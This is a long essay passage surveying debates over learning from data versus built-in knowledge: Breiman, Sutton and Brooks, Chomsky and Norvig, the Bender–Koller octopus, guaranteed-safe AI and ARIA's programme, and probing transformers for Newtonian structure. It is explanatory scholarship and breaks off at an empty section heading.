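A believer in rules might answer that a model built on knowledge of the subject is safer. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) attacks a version of this idea within statistics. He describes two cultures. One assumes that a particular kind of random process produced the data and uses the data to estimate the parameters of that process. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for an algorithm that predicts well. According to Norvig, Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture. *The Two Cultures* (Kass, 2021) recalls that in the 1990s Breiman watched computer scientists largely ignore traditional statistics and often succeed.

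An assumption about the process that produced the data may be wrong. Suppose an economist assumes that every year of schooling raises wages by the same amount, and estimates that amount from a survey. If most of the gain comes in the year when people finish a degree, the estimate will be too high for most years and too low for that one, however precise it is. Norvig remembers a leader of the Viking missions to Mars joking that the job was to land on the geologists' model of Mars, not on Mars itself.

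Breiman proposed judging models by how well they predict new data. This is a sensible test, but it doesn't show that the best predictor describes the underlying process correctly. Breiman himself pointed out that complex problems usually have many different models that fit about equally well. He was willing to give up on identifying the true one, which is more reasonable if the goal is a forecast than if it is an explanation. He wanted statisticians to use a wider range of tools alongside models of processes, instead of relying only on those models.

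### More data or better algorithms

Banko and Brill, two researchers at Microsoft, were trying to improve a grammar checker. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they first tried giving existing learning algorithms much more data, instead of refining the algorithms or using more sophisticated features of the text. The task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". Nobody had to label the examples by hand, because well-edited text already contains the correct word. The program hides that word and uses it as the answer.

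In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill tested how well programs could choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than", when given more data. They collected a billion words, a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this problem, and trained four learning algorithms on larger and larger parts of the collection. The simplest algorithm looked only at the words immediately before and after the one to be chosen. All four were still improving at a billion words, and their accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in data. Combining several algorithms by a vote, a popular way to get more out of a small collection, gave little benefit beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest collections.

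Banko and Brill tested on text from the Wall Street Journal and kept that newspaper out of the training data. The result therefore doesn't depend on training and testing on the same publication, although the training data included other news articles.

A large quantity of data was not enough by itself. In another experiment, Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, then let them label more text and kept the cases on which all ten agreed. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy from training only on correct labels.

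| Training data | then / than | among / between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct labels | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus 10 million words labelled automatically | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| The same, plus 100 million words labelled automatically | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus 500 million words labelled automatically | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words, correct labels | 98.8% | 90.2% |

Automatically labeled data helped a little and then stopped helping, probably because the cases on which ten similar classifiers agree are not a representative sample of the language. With no new ideas, a thousand times as much correctly labeled data cut the errors on "then" and "than" by about two-thirds and those on "among" and "between" by nearly half. These gains are large, but if every tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement, each improvement needs ten times as much data as the last,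 and few tasks have free labels.

Halevy and colleagues argued from results like these that if language has no elegant theory, researchers should stop looking for one and use the data they have. They noted that physics explains a great deal with equations as short as f = ma, while an informal and incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. In 2006 Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but it was a million times larger than the carefully annotated collection that one of them had been excited to use as a student. Writing knowledge by hand was expensive by comparison, and one project had spent $10,000 a page encoding part of a chemistry textbook.

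They also explain why speech recognition and translation succeeded before some tasks that look easier. People transcribe speech and translate documents every day for their own purposes, which produces many examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. Hardly anyone labels the parts of speech in a sentence unless a researcher pays them to, and experts often disagree about the labels.

Halevy and colleagues' boldest claim is that enough data can make general rules unnecessary. They cite a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object, such as a car, from a photograph and fills the gap with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of photographs and quite well with millions. The number of possible photographs is enormous, but people care about only a limited number of differences between them. For many tasks, Halevy and colleagues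 argue, a billion or so examples come close to a "closed set" that covers everything needed.

This is an attempt to satisfy the condition of the sample-size formula by collecting nearly everything. It is plausible for patches of sky and grass but less plausible for language because, according to the same article, web data consists largely of events that are individually rare but common together. A collection of any size will miss some of these events.

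The general advice has lasted better than some of the details. Halevy and colleagues recommended working directly with words, and thought that abstract representations with no counterpart in language were hard to learn and tended to lose information. Neural networks, which have replaced the phrase tables, learn representations of that kind. Halevy and colleagues also warned against a "false dichotomy" between hand-written grammars and simple word counts, since a system could learn from data and still represent relations explicitly. One system they describe answered a question about which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis by combining two statements from the web, that kale is high in calcium and that calcium helps prevent the disease.

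### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against building in knowledge is Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know into their programs, which helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back. Then a rival approach that uses far more computation, through search or learning, makes the breakthrough. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Available computing power hardly changes over the length of a typical project, so adding knowledge looks like the best way to make progress, but over a slightly longer period vastly more computing power becomes available.

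Sutton gives four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and programs there also learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical models that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or simple shapes such as cylinders, but neural networks do much better without those steps.

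Sutton also argues that the contents of minds, including how people think about space, objects and other agents, are endlessly complex because the world is. He concludes that researchers should build into machines only the methods for discovering such things, and let the machines make the discoveries.

The chess case fits this conclusion less well than the others, since learning played little part in the 1997 victory. The program relied on search over explicit moves, the method that Newell and Simon placed at the centre of the symbolic approach. Search did better than hand-written knowledge of good chess, but the program still had the exact rules of the game. All the cases also come from areas where examples are plentiful. A Go program can generate more by playing itself, and there are vast numbers of recordings and images. AI100 gives the contrasting example of predicting whether heart-lung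 transplants will succeed. Surgeons have performed only a few hundred, and faster computers can't add to that data.

### Brooks's reply

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that every AI success has needed a lot of human ingenuity, and that Sutton overlooks where it was applied. Convolutional networks, the kind behind the progress in vision, can detect the same small patterns at every position in an image because people designed them with the knowledge that an object is the same object wherever it appears. Brooks estimates that learning this from scratch would multiply the computation needed for training many times over.

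The networks of the time also lacked other useful knowledge. One network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. More labelled images could correct this, but Brooks considers that "sleight of hand", since people would be putting their knowledge into the labels instead of the program. The same applies to designing a suitable network for each problem.

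Sutton already concedes part of this in his essay, where he mentions that modern vision networks use convolution and certain other invariances. He and Brooks differ over which kinds of built-in knowledge count. It seems fair to distinguish the idea that objects can appear anywhere, which helps with almost any image, from MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides*, which helps with one bacterium. People had to work out the general idea only once, but a system built from rules like MYCIN's needs more human ingenuity for every new subject. On this reading, Brooks is right that people built structure into the successful systems, but that structure was general enough to leave most of Sutton's lesson intact.

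The objection about labels has less force against language models, which start by predicting text that nobody has labelled for the purpose. Rothschild still finds human insight at an earlier stage, when researchers saw how to recast language, image generation and game-playing so that data could correct a network's guesses. Faster hardware would have achieved little without that work. Once it was done, much the same learning mechanism worked for all three, although they are very different problems. This supports Brooks's view that the ideas came from people, and also Sutton's view that one general method can go a long way.

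Brooks also objected to the energy and money that learning from data requires. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that chips were improving more slowly. Models kept growing despite the slowdown because companies bought more chips. His complaint that universities would be unable to afford the largest training runs has proved more accurate.

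### Sutton on language models

Sutton is not sure that language models follow the lesson, though they might look like its greatest success. In a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh podcast, he agreed that they use enormous computation, but added that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. In his essay, he had called for machines "that can discover like we can", whereas a model that imitates human writing starts with what people have already discovered. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake such models eventually. Rothschild quotes his remark from the same interview that supervised learning, in which a learner receives the correct answers, "is not something that happens in nature".

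Rothschild replies that the correct answers don't have to come from a teacher, as next-word prediction shows, and that an animal's brain may generate something similar in its own way. This is a reasonable reply about the learning mechanism, but it doesn't address Sutton's worry about the source of the knowledge, because people wrote the text the model learns to predict. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers comes closer to what Sutton wants, since the model learns from its own attempts, but it still starts with what the model learned from human writing.

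## Why some distrust systems learned from data

Sutton worries that language models start from what people have already discovered. Other critics distrust learned systems for quite different reasons, and many accept that the systems work. They object that predicting something does not explain it, that a system cannot learn what words mean from text alone, that a model can predict correctly with wrong values for hidden quantities, and that doing well on average does not guarantee doing well on the next case.

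### Prediction and explanation

At a 2011 symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the success of statistical models of language. Chomsky said there had been some successes and a lot of failures, and that the field's notion of success was new in the history of science. "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data," he said, in the transcript that Norvig quotes. According to Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, he also said that a scientist could produce a statistical simulation of the dance a bee performs on returning to the hive without asking why the bee dances.

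Even if a machine predicted every next word of English perfectly, a linguist would not learn from it why English has the grammar it has. Similarly, a harbour master's record of tides does not show that the moon's pull causes them.

Chomsky had argued since the 1950s that statistical models could not even get the facts of grammar right. Take these two sentences:

- I never, ever, ever, ever fiddle with electrical equipment.
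- She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment.

The statistical model he had in mind was a Markov chain, which chooses each word based on a fixed number of words before it. If the three words before the verb are "ever, ever, ever", a chain that uses three words must give "fiddles" the same probability whether the subject is "I" or "she". A chain that uses ten words has the same problem when "ever" is repeated ten times, and so does a chain of any fixed length if there are enough repetitions.

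Norvig accepts the argument but points out that it rules out chains, not statistical models in general. A model only has to keep track of whether the subject goes with "fiddle" or "fiddles" across any number of "evers". Quite simple models can do this, and probabilistic grammars, which build sentences as trees, can handle much harder cases. A transformer can instead give weight to "she" however many "evers" follow, provided the sentence fits into its input.

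In a famous example from 1957, Chomsky wrote that neither "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor its reversal, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", had ever occurred, yet only the first is grammatical. In 1969 he called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion, mainly because a new sentence would have a probability of zero on any interpretation he knew, even though people produce new sentences all the time.

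The usual remedy is smoothing, which reserves some probability for sequences that are missing from the data. Most sequences will always be missing, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows a quadrillion different runs of three words. The simplest kind of smoothing adds one to every count. If V is the size of the vocabulary, the probability of a word given the word before it is

(count of the pair + 1) / (count of the first word + V).

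Suppose "green" occurs 1,000 times in the data and "green ideas" never does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, "ideas" has a probability of 1/101,000 after "green", which is small but not zero.

The computer scientist Fernando Pereira used a better method, in which the model also learned categories of words from newspaper text. The phrase "green ideas" may never have appeared in that text, but words that behave like "green" often come before words that behave like "ideas". Pereira's model rated Chomsky's sentence 200,000 times more probable than its reversal. In case the sentence had appeared in the newspapers, Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, without categories, trained on books from 1800 to 1954. That model still rated the sentence about 10,000 times more probable than its reversal.

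These results refute the claim that statistics cannot tell the two sentences apart, but they don't explain why English puts adjectives before nouns. Norvig treats this lack of explanation as Chomsky's main complaint. He concedes that engineering success is not the only measure of science, and that nobody can understand a model by reading billions of parameters. But he takes success as evidence, though not proof, that a model has something right, and he denies that prediction and insight are opposites. His example is the ideal gas law, P = NkT/V, which gives the pressure of a gas from the number of molecules N, the temperature T, the volume V and a constant k. The law ignores the paths of individual molecules, yet it predicts the pressure well and offers an insight that a list of those paths would not.

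Norvig also thinks that grammar is partly a matter of degree. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet somebody wrote "It quaked her bowels." Linguists who use strict rules have to either dismiss the sentence as an error or change a rule and allow many bad sentences. A probabilistic model can treat the usage as rare. Listening also involves probability, because the hearer has to work out the most likely message from noisy sound. Chomsky concentrated on speakers, and an account without probabilities is more natural for them because they already know what they want to express.

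Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* separates Chomsky's view of the goals of science from his view of its methods. In a 2010 lecture, Chomsky had argued about methods that physicists do not look for the laws of motion in videos of falling leaves, and that nobody would study bees by collecting a huge library of videos of them. Bees are a poor example, because researchers have learned much about them by recording their behaviour in detail. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on bees, distrusted elaborate laboratory apparatus. He had taken up the subject because a laboratory scientist had wrongly concluded that bees were colour-blind. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee divided her time among her tasks on each of the 25 days of her life. In 2005 another team fitted bees that had followed a dance with small radar transponders and published their flight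 paths. The team managed to track only 17 bees, and data on thousands would probably have been useful to them.

Chomsky has the better case on the goals of science. The Language Log post agrees that science mainly aims to explain, and von Frisch collected his observations to find out what the bees' dance communicates, which is the direction and distance of food. Norvig replies that the articles in recent issues of Science and Cell were all more concerned with accurate modelling than with insight, but he judged them from their titles and abstracts and admits that he may be biased. Still, Chomsky's argument gives no reason to expect a good predictor to fail at its task. A mechanical bee that simulated the dance accurately enough might send real bees to the right meadow even if its builders did not understand why the dance worked.

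### The octopus on the cable

An argument about meaning seems to cast more direct doubt on what these systems can do. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form, which for a language model is text, has "a priori no way to learn meaning". In their illustration, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it starts answering one of the islanders, A, in place of the other. It handles small talk well, but then A asks how to build a coconut catapult, or what to do about a bear that has just appeared. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that the octopus can answer convincingly only if it understands A's situation.

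The story supports two claims, one about meaning and one about behaviour. For Bender and Koller, understanding a message involves connecting its words with what the speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus has only the words. The claim about behaviour, as Guerzhoy (2024) puts it in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, is that harder questions are bound to reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding is.

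*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the first claim under some definitions of "meaning" but points out an odd consequence. A translation program could have a rich world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change, and use it to interpret every sentence. If it built that model from text alone, it would still count as working without meaning. The first claim can therefore be true by definition and leave open what such a program could do. The article also criticises researchers who cite Bender and Koller to motivate changing how language models are trained. If Bender and Koller's argument is sound, no such change can help as long as the training data are only text.

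Whether a model trained on text can learn meaning also depends on what "meaning" includes. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished a word's reference, which is the thing it stands for, from its sense, which is roughly the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but have different senses. A reader who had never seen the sky could learn from books that one appears before sunrise and the other after sunset. A model trained on text may therefore have a good deal of meaning if meaning includes sense, but if meaning is only reference, the model lacks it unless the text somehow supplies reference indirectly.

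Reference itself is less clear-cut than the story suggests. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) sets out the worry with apples. A language model has never touched or tasted one and cannot sort apples from oranges, so perhaps its word "apple" has no more meaning than a figure that ants happen to trace in the sand. But ants have no connection with anyone who has seen the thing their figure resembles, whereas a language model learned the word from people who eat apples. Plenty of English speakers know aardvarks only from what others have said or written, and they still mean aardvarks when they use the word. (They have at least met other animals, so the comparison with a language model is not exact.)

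There is also evidence that text contains a surprising amount of information about how things look. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar uses have similar embeddings. Vision models do the same for pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which discusses the octopus directly, reports that researchers can map the embeddings of words onto those of pictures and use a word to retrieve the right visual concept. In both sets of embeddings, "cat" is near "dog" and far from "lorry", and enough relations like these make it possible to line up the two sets. The result counts against the idea that text contains only patterns of words. It is weaker evidence that a text model can refer to things in the world, because if researchers fit the map using known pairs of words and pictures, those pairs supply the link to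 the world that the octopus lacked.

The prediction about behaviour has held up less well than the claim about meaning. The octopus overheard only two islanders, but a language model trains on trillions of words, including many about levers, rope, coconuts and bears. A current model can give A sensible advice on both problems. Many models also learn from images and from feedback on their answers, so the premise that they train only on form no longer holds for them. Good advice about bears doesn't settle whether the model represents anything like a bear. The octopus story can't settle that either, but researchers can investigate it with experiments.

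### Right predictions from wrong quantities

Even a system with plenty of contact with the world can predict well and be wrong about a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as what a person wants. Suppose that a canteen sells soup and salad, and that Ana buys one or the other every working day. She likes soup in cold weather and doesn't care about the price. The canteen usually charges £4 for soup on cold days, when demand is high, and £3 on warm ones. Here is how often she buys soup over 200 days:

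| | Soup costs £4 | Soup costs £3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold days | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
| Warm days | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| All days | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

An analyst who has the prices but not the weather fits a model in which Ana's liking for soup depends on its price. In the best fit, she buys soup with a probability of 74% when it costs £4 and 26% when it costs £3. This works well in an ordinary year. The model correctly predicts a total of 74 + 26 = 100 bowls, and guessing the likelier meal each day is right on 148 days out of 200. Someone who knew the weather would be right on 160. But the model fits the data by treating Ana as if she liked soup more when it cost more, which she does not. If the canteen starts charging £4 every day, the model predicts 148 bowls, but Ana buys 100.

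Statisticians call such a model mis-specified, because no setting of its numbers describes how Ana actually chooses. This differs from overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in a small sample. More data corrects overfitting, but ten more years of the same records would only make the 74% and the 26% more precise. Adding the weather would help, since the first two rows of the table show that Ana's choice depends on the temperature and not on the price.

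A mis-specified model may have no correct value to find. No straight line has the correct slope for the handshake table, because the steps keep growing. Similarly, a programmer can label a number in a model "preference" although nothing in the person corresponds to it. An assistant that inferred its user's wishes from behaviour could make this mistake whenever the user acted from habit, ignorance or error, and it might still predict the behaviour very well.

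Part of the answer is to test an inferred quantity's predictions in many situations, including deliberately altered ones. The canteen could set its prices by tossing a coin for a month, which would soon expose the mistake. Pearl objects more generally that observations alone cannot settle what an intervention would do. A flexible network with access to the weather, the calendar and the menu would also be less likely to go wrong than a model with a single input. But nothing in a large network need correspond to Ana's liking for soup, so the analyst would have no obvious place to look for it.

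Natural scientists usually care most about hidden quantities. Physicists, for example, study forces, charges and dark matter, almost none of which they can observe directly. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Position*, describe machine learning as a field in which "only the data exist" and a model is good if it predicts data withheld from training. Its users will replace a network of 23 layers with one of 42 because they care about the predictions, not the internal values. Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason's discovery that the universe is expanding mattered for what it revealed about the universe's age and evolution. Hogg and Villar suggest that a network that predicted the same measurements for new galaxies would not have impressed anyone as much. They add that the Ptolemaic system predicted the positions of the planets as well as Kepler's ellipses did, but scientists preferred Kepler's system because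 it fitted better with other ideas about the sun and gravity.

They also identify two ways in which learned models can mislead scientists who have tested them carefully. The first is a bias too small to notice in any single case. Suppose a network estimates the temperatures of stars with random errors of about 100 degrees and a constant error of 20 degrees. For one star, the constant error hardly matters. If an astronomer averages the estimates for 10,000 stars, the random error in the average shrinks to about 1 degree, but the constant error is still 20 degrees.

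The other danger comes from networks that imitate expensive simulations. Two teams might each use such a network to interpret a large experiment, with one getting the expected result and the other finding something astonishing. Repeating either analysis with the full simulation is so expensive that funders will pay to check only the surprising one. Errors that agree with expectations then go uncorrected. Hogg and Villar see no easy remedy, because nobody can test the imitation on every case that matters.

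Hogg and Villar still recommend learned models for the parts of a project that scientists need to handle well but not to understand. Astronomers who map the faint radiation left over from the early universe must first remove the light of the Milky Way, and a flexible model does this without any account of what produced that light. Flexibility can also make a causal claim safer. If a flexible model cannot explain an effect by the weather, the calendar and everything else on record, the case for the remaining cause is stronger. Hogg and Villar also point out that data outlast theories. The observations stayed the same when general relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

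### Averages and guarantees

Some critics want guarantees of safety, not just predictions or explanations. The sample-size formula for spam filters limits only a filter's average error on messages like those in the sample, which isn't enough if one failure could be a disaster or if somebody is searching for failures. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

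They suggest that a self-driving car that completes a million miles without help probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. This is a little generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving that far without help. Even a much longer test would be a reliable guide only if conditions on the roads stayed the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they got used to them.

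Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the most dangerous systems come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Unlike the world model in the translation program, it is separate from the AI system and ideally open to inspection. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

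For example, the world model for a warehouse robot might state that the robot travels at no more than 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and slows by 4 metres per second each second when braking. The specification is that it must never touch a person who is standing still. At top speed, the robot covers 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres before braking takes effect and another 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres while braking. A verifier can therefore prove that the robot is safe if it always starts to brake when a person is 1 metre ahead. The proof covers every speed up to the limit, including untested ones. A neural network can plan the robot's route, and nobody has to understand the network as long as a simple program can override it and apply the brakes.

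Now somebody spills water on the floor, and the brakes slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second. It needs 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 metres to stop, so it hits the person. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only to a dry floor.

The main objection to the proposal is that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a software developer who maintained a widely used testing library argues that the approach has therefore only moved the problem. The speaker would rather work out directly what might go wrong. The specification is also hard to write. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a model of what people might do with the advice.

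Dalrymple and colleagues reply, among other things, that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which the proof cannot supply.

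They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and people can at least read and check the ones in a world model. For example, a warehouse manager who sees that a robot's model assumes a dry floor knows to keep the floor dry.

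Steve Omohundro, another supporter of the approach, answers the objection differently in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify whatever they already have, and that physics already provides precise models of many materials and machines. Another commenter accepts this for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects elsewhere. A harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and a proof could rule this out only if it included a model of that database.

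*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores a computer game without knowing the rules, writes down the rules it infers, and uses the proof checker Lean to prove the minimum cost of winning. The system was tested three times on each of two levels. Lean accepted all six proofs, but two of them gave the wrong minimum cost for the actual game. On one level, the system calculated a minimum cost equivalent to 20 moves instead of 19 because it had not discovered one way to collect fuel. On the other, it calculated 47 instead of 36 because it attributed a failed shot to limited range when terrain had blocked it.

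When the researchers told the system only that a cheaper win existed, it found both faulty rules and proved the correct figures. This supports the claim that explicit assumptions are easier to repair. However, the researchers knew about the cheaper win only because they had searched the game exhaustively, which nobody can do for a hospital or an economy.

Computer programs are an easier case because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs, but some assumptions remain. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which covers machine-checked repairs to real software, still assumes that the axioms behind the proofs are sound and that the program that runs matches the one the proof describes.

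The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice has moved towards software for related reasons. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to train specialised models for writing proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

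Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, reports in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million for those models has gone to tools that let AI agents write and check formal proofs. She judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, due to end in late 2027, now concentrates first on cybersecurity, where an earlier DARPA project showed that verified software could withstand sustained attack, even aboard a crewed helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million and confirms that a planned second round of funding for physical applications, such as energy grids, will not go ahead, though existing projects will finish. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to physical systems later. She also expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and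 assumptions, which people will have to check.

### Science, ability and safety

Chomsky's complaint is about science, as is most of Hogg and Villar's. A model that gave perfect advice about bears and coconuts would not resolve his complaint, because its users might still know no more about English. The octopus argument is partly about ability, because it predicts that models will fail, and the success of better models has answered much of that part. Other doubts about ability remain. Some suspect that networks rely on shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, and the computer scientist François Chollet objects that skill at familiar tasks does not show an ability to learn new ones.

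Errors about hidden quantities matter to both science and safety, since the same error can spoil a measurement of the universe or lead an assistant to pursue something its user never wanted. The demand for guarantees is only about safety, and greater ability does not satisfy it, because a more capable system may fail less often but do more damage when it does. A guarantee would not satisfy the other critics either, since a proof that a robot will stop in time applies equally to people and objects and does not require the robot to understand people.

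## Does good prediction mean the structure has been learned?

Nobody can tell by looking at a hundred million weights whether a network has learned something more like the handshake formula or the handshake table. Researchers therefore train networks on simple domains whose structure they already know, such as planetary orbits, board games and street maps, and look for that structure in the network.

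The claim that a network has learned the structure can mean three things. Suppose a network predicts where a planet will be next. First, the planet's distance from the sun may be readable, meaning that a researcher can calculate it from the network's internal numbers with a simple formula. Second, the network may use the distance to make its prediction, so that changing those numbers to indicate a greater distance changes the predicted position as a greater distance should. Third, what the network has learned about distance may help it with new tasks, so that it quickly learns to estimate, say, the force of gravity on the planet.

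None of these claims guarantees the others, though people often treat them as one. The claim that the distance can be read from the network is the weakest, because the network receives the planet's position, which determines the distance. A researcher might therefore be able to read the distance from a network that had learned nothing.

### Planetary orbits

Kepler's ellipses predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers many things besides orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits as Kepler did had also learned Newton's mechanics.

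They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote each one out as a sequence of positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network predicted a position by choosing bins, much as a language model chooses the next word. After training on 20 billion tokens, a transformer with 109 million weights predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation. When predicting one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a guess that the planet doesn't move.

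To find out what else the network had learned, the team devised an inductive bias probe. With only a few examples of a new task, a learner has to rely on its inductive bias, so its guesses can reveal what it treats as alike. The simplest case involves a counter that starts at the left end of a row of five squares and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The probe works like this:

1. Train a network to predict the next move from long lists of moves.
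2. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 lists of moves according to the square on which each list ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those 100 lists, which means training it a little further so that it produces labels instead of moves.
4. Have the copy label other lists.
5. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square. If the network keeps track of the square, each of its copies should give both lists the same label, and should often give different labels to lists that end on different squares. The transformer scored 0.48 on agreement and 0.68 on difference, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet both networks had always chosen a legal move as their top prediction.

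For orbits, the team replaced the square with the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine a planet's motion in Newtonian mechanics. The network then had to predict simple functions of those quantities. It did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

The team also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. The symbols are those of Newton's law.

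| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. When the team gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

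Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That goes a little too far, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same pool of test systems. The network clearly failed, but a more cautious reading is that its force predictions followed no short formula, so the search found a different accidental fit each time.

The force test was also hard for a reason mostly unrelated to understanding gravity. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but in these simulations that mass hardly affects the recorded positions, because the star is much heavier and the planets do not pull on each other. The team allowed for this by supplying two true force values from every test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

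A more serious limitation is that the simulation produced its orbits by solving Kepler's equation. A network could predict every position in the data by fitting ellipses, and learning the force would not have improved its predictions. The experiment shows that a network can predict extremely well without learning Newtonian structure, but it does not show that a network would fail to learn that structure if accurate prediction required it.

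### Reading the force without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it can damage what researchers want to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network's weights. They fitted a linear probe, which calculates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, and tested it on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training distribution. Its force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 after the whole network was fine-tuned.

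A linear probe applied directly to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so the network had computed some of the information itself. The team found that fine-tuning weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not of mass. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the stars' masses varied in the original training data.

Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have learned structure that it hadn't. In a simulated supernova, none of the networks predicted well, and a linear probe found almost no trace of the energy the team was looking for. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because it taught the network to predict the energy during the test.

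This is a good reply to the claim that the orbit network contained nothing like a force. But a correlation of 0.91 accounts for only about 83% of the variation, which is far from a precise law, and Internò and colleagues did not alter the force inside the network to see whether its predictions changed. The original complaint is also still partly right, because if ordinary fine-tuning removes a quantity, the network does not carry it over to new tasks when people adapt it that way.

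### From ellipses to forces

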